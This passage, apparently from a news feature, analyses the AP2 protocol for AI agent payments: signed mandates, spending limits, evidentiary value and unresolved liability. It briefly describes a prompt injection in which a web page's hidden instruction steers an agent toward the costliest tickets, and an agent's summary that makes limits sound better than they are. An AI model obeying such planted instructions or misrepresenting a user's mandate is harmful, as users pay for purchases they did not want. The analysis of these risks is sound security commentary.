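The agent may have chosen badly, or a web page may have contained a hidden instruction to prefer the most expensive tickets at the back. The checks would give the same result in both cases. A thief who rewrote a bank payment had to replace the payee, but a dishonest seller can get paid without breaking any limit if the limits are loose enough.

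AP2's designers have two replies. The first accepts that prompt injection can make an agent choose a bad product, but argues that enforcing the limits keeps the worst outcome "strictly bounded". This is convincing when the mandate covers one pair of sneakers from one merchant at up to $200. It is less reassuring when the mandate covers a year of payments to a long list of merchants, or when nobody is obliged to stop an agent from using the same mandate twice. The Bybit theft showed that a signature that moves no money itself can lead to a far larger loss than a single payment.

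Second, the mandates and receipts provide evidence. In a dispute, a card network can compare what the user signed with what the merchant sold. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that banks and regulators will still need to know what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it, even though the user was absent when the agent paid. An ordinary card payment records neither. If the agent had spent $1,200 on the tickets, the mandate would show that somebody failed to enforce the limit.

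The same evidence supports the merchant in the case of the seats at the back, because it shows that the user agreed to pay up to $1,000 for any two tickets. The user may have told the agent about the main stage, but that conversation is not part of the signed mandate. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request before the user approves. The user can then notice that the main stage is missing, but only if the trusted surface displays the actual limits and not a summary from the agent that makes them sound better than they are.

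The specification also claims too much when it describes verified mandates as evidence of what the user "saw". A signature covers data, not what appears on a screen, which was Schneier's point about Alice. Proving what the user saw would require showing that the trusted surface displayed the mandate correctly. If the agent's provider ran that surface and signed the mandate with its own key, the main evidence would come from the company whose agent made the purchase.

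AP2's evidence is meant to help payment networks assign responsibility, but the specification does not set out who pays or how disputes are resolved. A network could make the agent's provider liable when an agent ignores an instruction that was never turned into a limit. It could also treat the user's signature as final, as banks often did with a correct code. The British consultation includes questions about liability for unauthorised payments, but a user with two bad seats would first have to establish whether the payment was unauthorised.
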